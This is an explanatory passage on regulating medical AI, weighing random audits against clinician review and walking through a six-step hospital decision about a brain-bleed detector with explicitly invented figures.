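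According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to test models with minimal clinician oversight. Once the models are in use, he wants experts to spot-check them or audit random samples. Where clinicians stay involved, he wants hospitals to give them clear, limited roles.

Random audits work well for common errors but poorly for rare dangers. In Moscow, experts check 80 random scans a month for each AI service, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time will make about eight errors in such a sample. But if a danger affects one patient in 1,000, an audit needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one example. At 80 a month, that would take more than three years. The auditor also has to look for anything dangerous, because someone who only checks the model's answers will miss a tumour the model missed.

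Audits also cost money. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, acknowledges that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, that poorer health systems may not be able to afford it, and that richer ones may have little incentive to do it. So the places that would gain most from a model that needs no specialist are the least likely to be able to audit it.

The main objection to Price's proposal is that less review may remove the only person able to notice something unexpected. A model tested thoroughly on its own task still has no input for a patient's fall three weeks ago. Alur and colleagues found that emergency doctors' extra information about bleeding patients helped even at scores just above and just below the cut-off for sending patients home, where an automatic rule would make its closest decisions. An audit might eventually reveal that such a rule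 was sending home patients on blood thinners, but only after some had been harmed.

The objection is strongest when the reviewer has met the patient. It is much weaker for a remote reader who sees only the image, and it has little force in a clinic where patients would get no diagnosis without the model. Price's idea of limited roles also suggests a compromise. The manufacturer would show that the model is safe on its own task without a reviewer, and the hospital would stop asking a clinician to repeat that task. The clinician would instead ask the patient a few questions outside the model's task, such as whether they have fallen or take blood thinners. Nobody appears to have compared this division of labour with ordinary review.

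### A decision about one bleed detector

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, 80 of them with a bleed, and is considering a detector that reorders the queue. These figures are invented.

1. State the use and the alternative. Radiologists will still read every scan, so the least the hospital can require is that they do no worse with the detector than without it. This step needs the manufacturer's intended use and a measurement of the radiologists' unaided performance. Suppose they miss 3% of bleeds, or 2.4 a month.
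2. Set the limit before seeing any results. The hospital decides to accept no more than 2.4 missed bleeds a month, and no increase in misses that need surgery. It needs a neurosurgeon to grade past misses by severity.
3. Measure the detector on local scans. It misses four of the 80 bleeds and flags 76. The evidence should include later diagnoses or a second reading, results for each type of bleed and scanner, and a count of scans that returned no result. The hospital should also time how long the four missed bleeds wait in the queue.
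4. Measure the review on errors the detector really makes. Radiologists catch 48 of 60 seeded misses, or 80%, and wrongly dismiss 1% of correct flags. That leaves 4 × 0.2 + 76 × 0.01, or about 1.6 missed bleeds a month. With only 60 seeds, the true catch rate could be as low as 68%, which would leave 2.0. Both are within the limit. False alarms need the same calculation.
5. Test dangers outside the task. Radiologists read scans that show a tumour and no bleed, half of them with the detector's output and half without. Suppose they report 27 of 30 tumours without it and 20 of 30 with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the hospital needs more scans before it can dismiss or confirm the problem.
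6. Decide, and set a date to decide again. If the detector passes, the hospital needs monthly monitoring data and a fresh test after any change of software or scanner. If it fails for one group of patients, the hospital can exclude them and repeat step 4. If further tests confirm that radiologists overlook more tumours with the detector on, and neither a statement of scope on the screen nor a second reader corrects this, the hospital should withdraw it, however many bleeds it finds.
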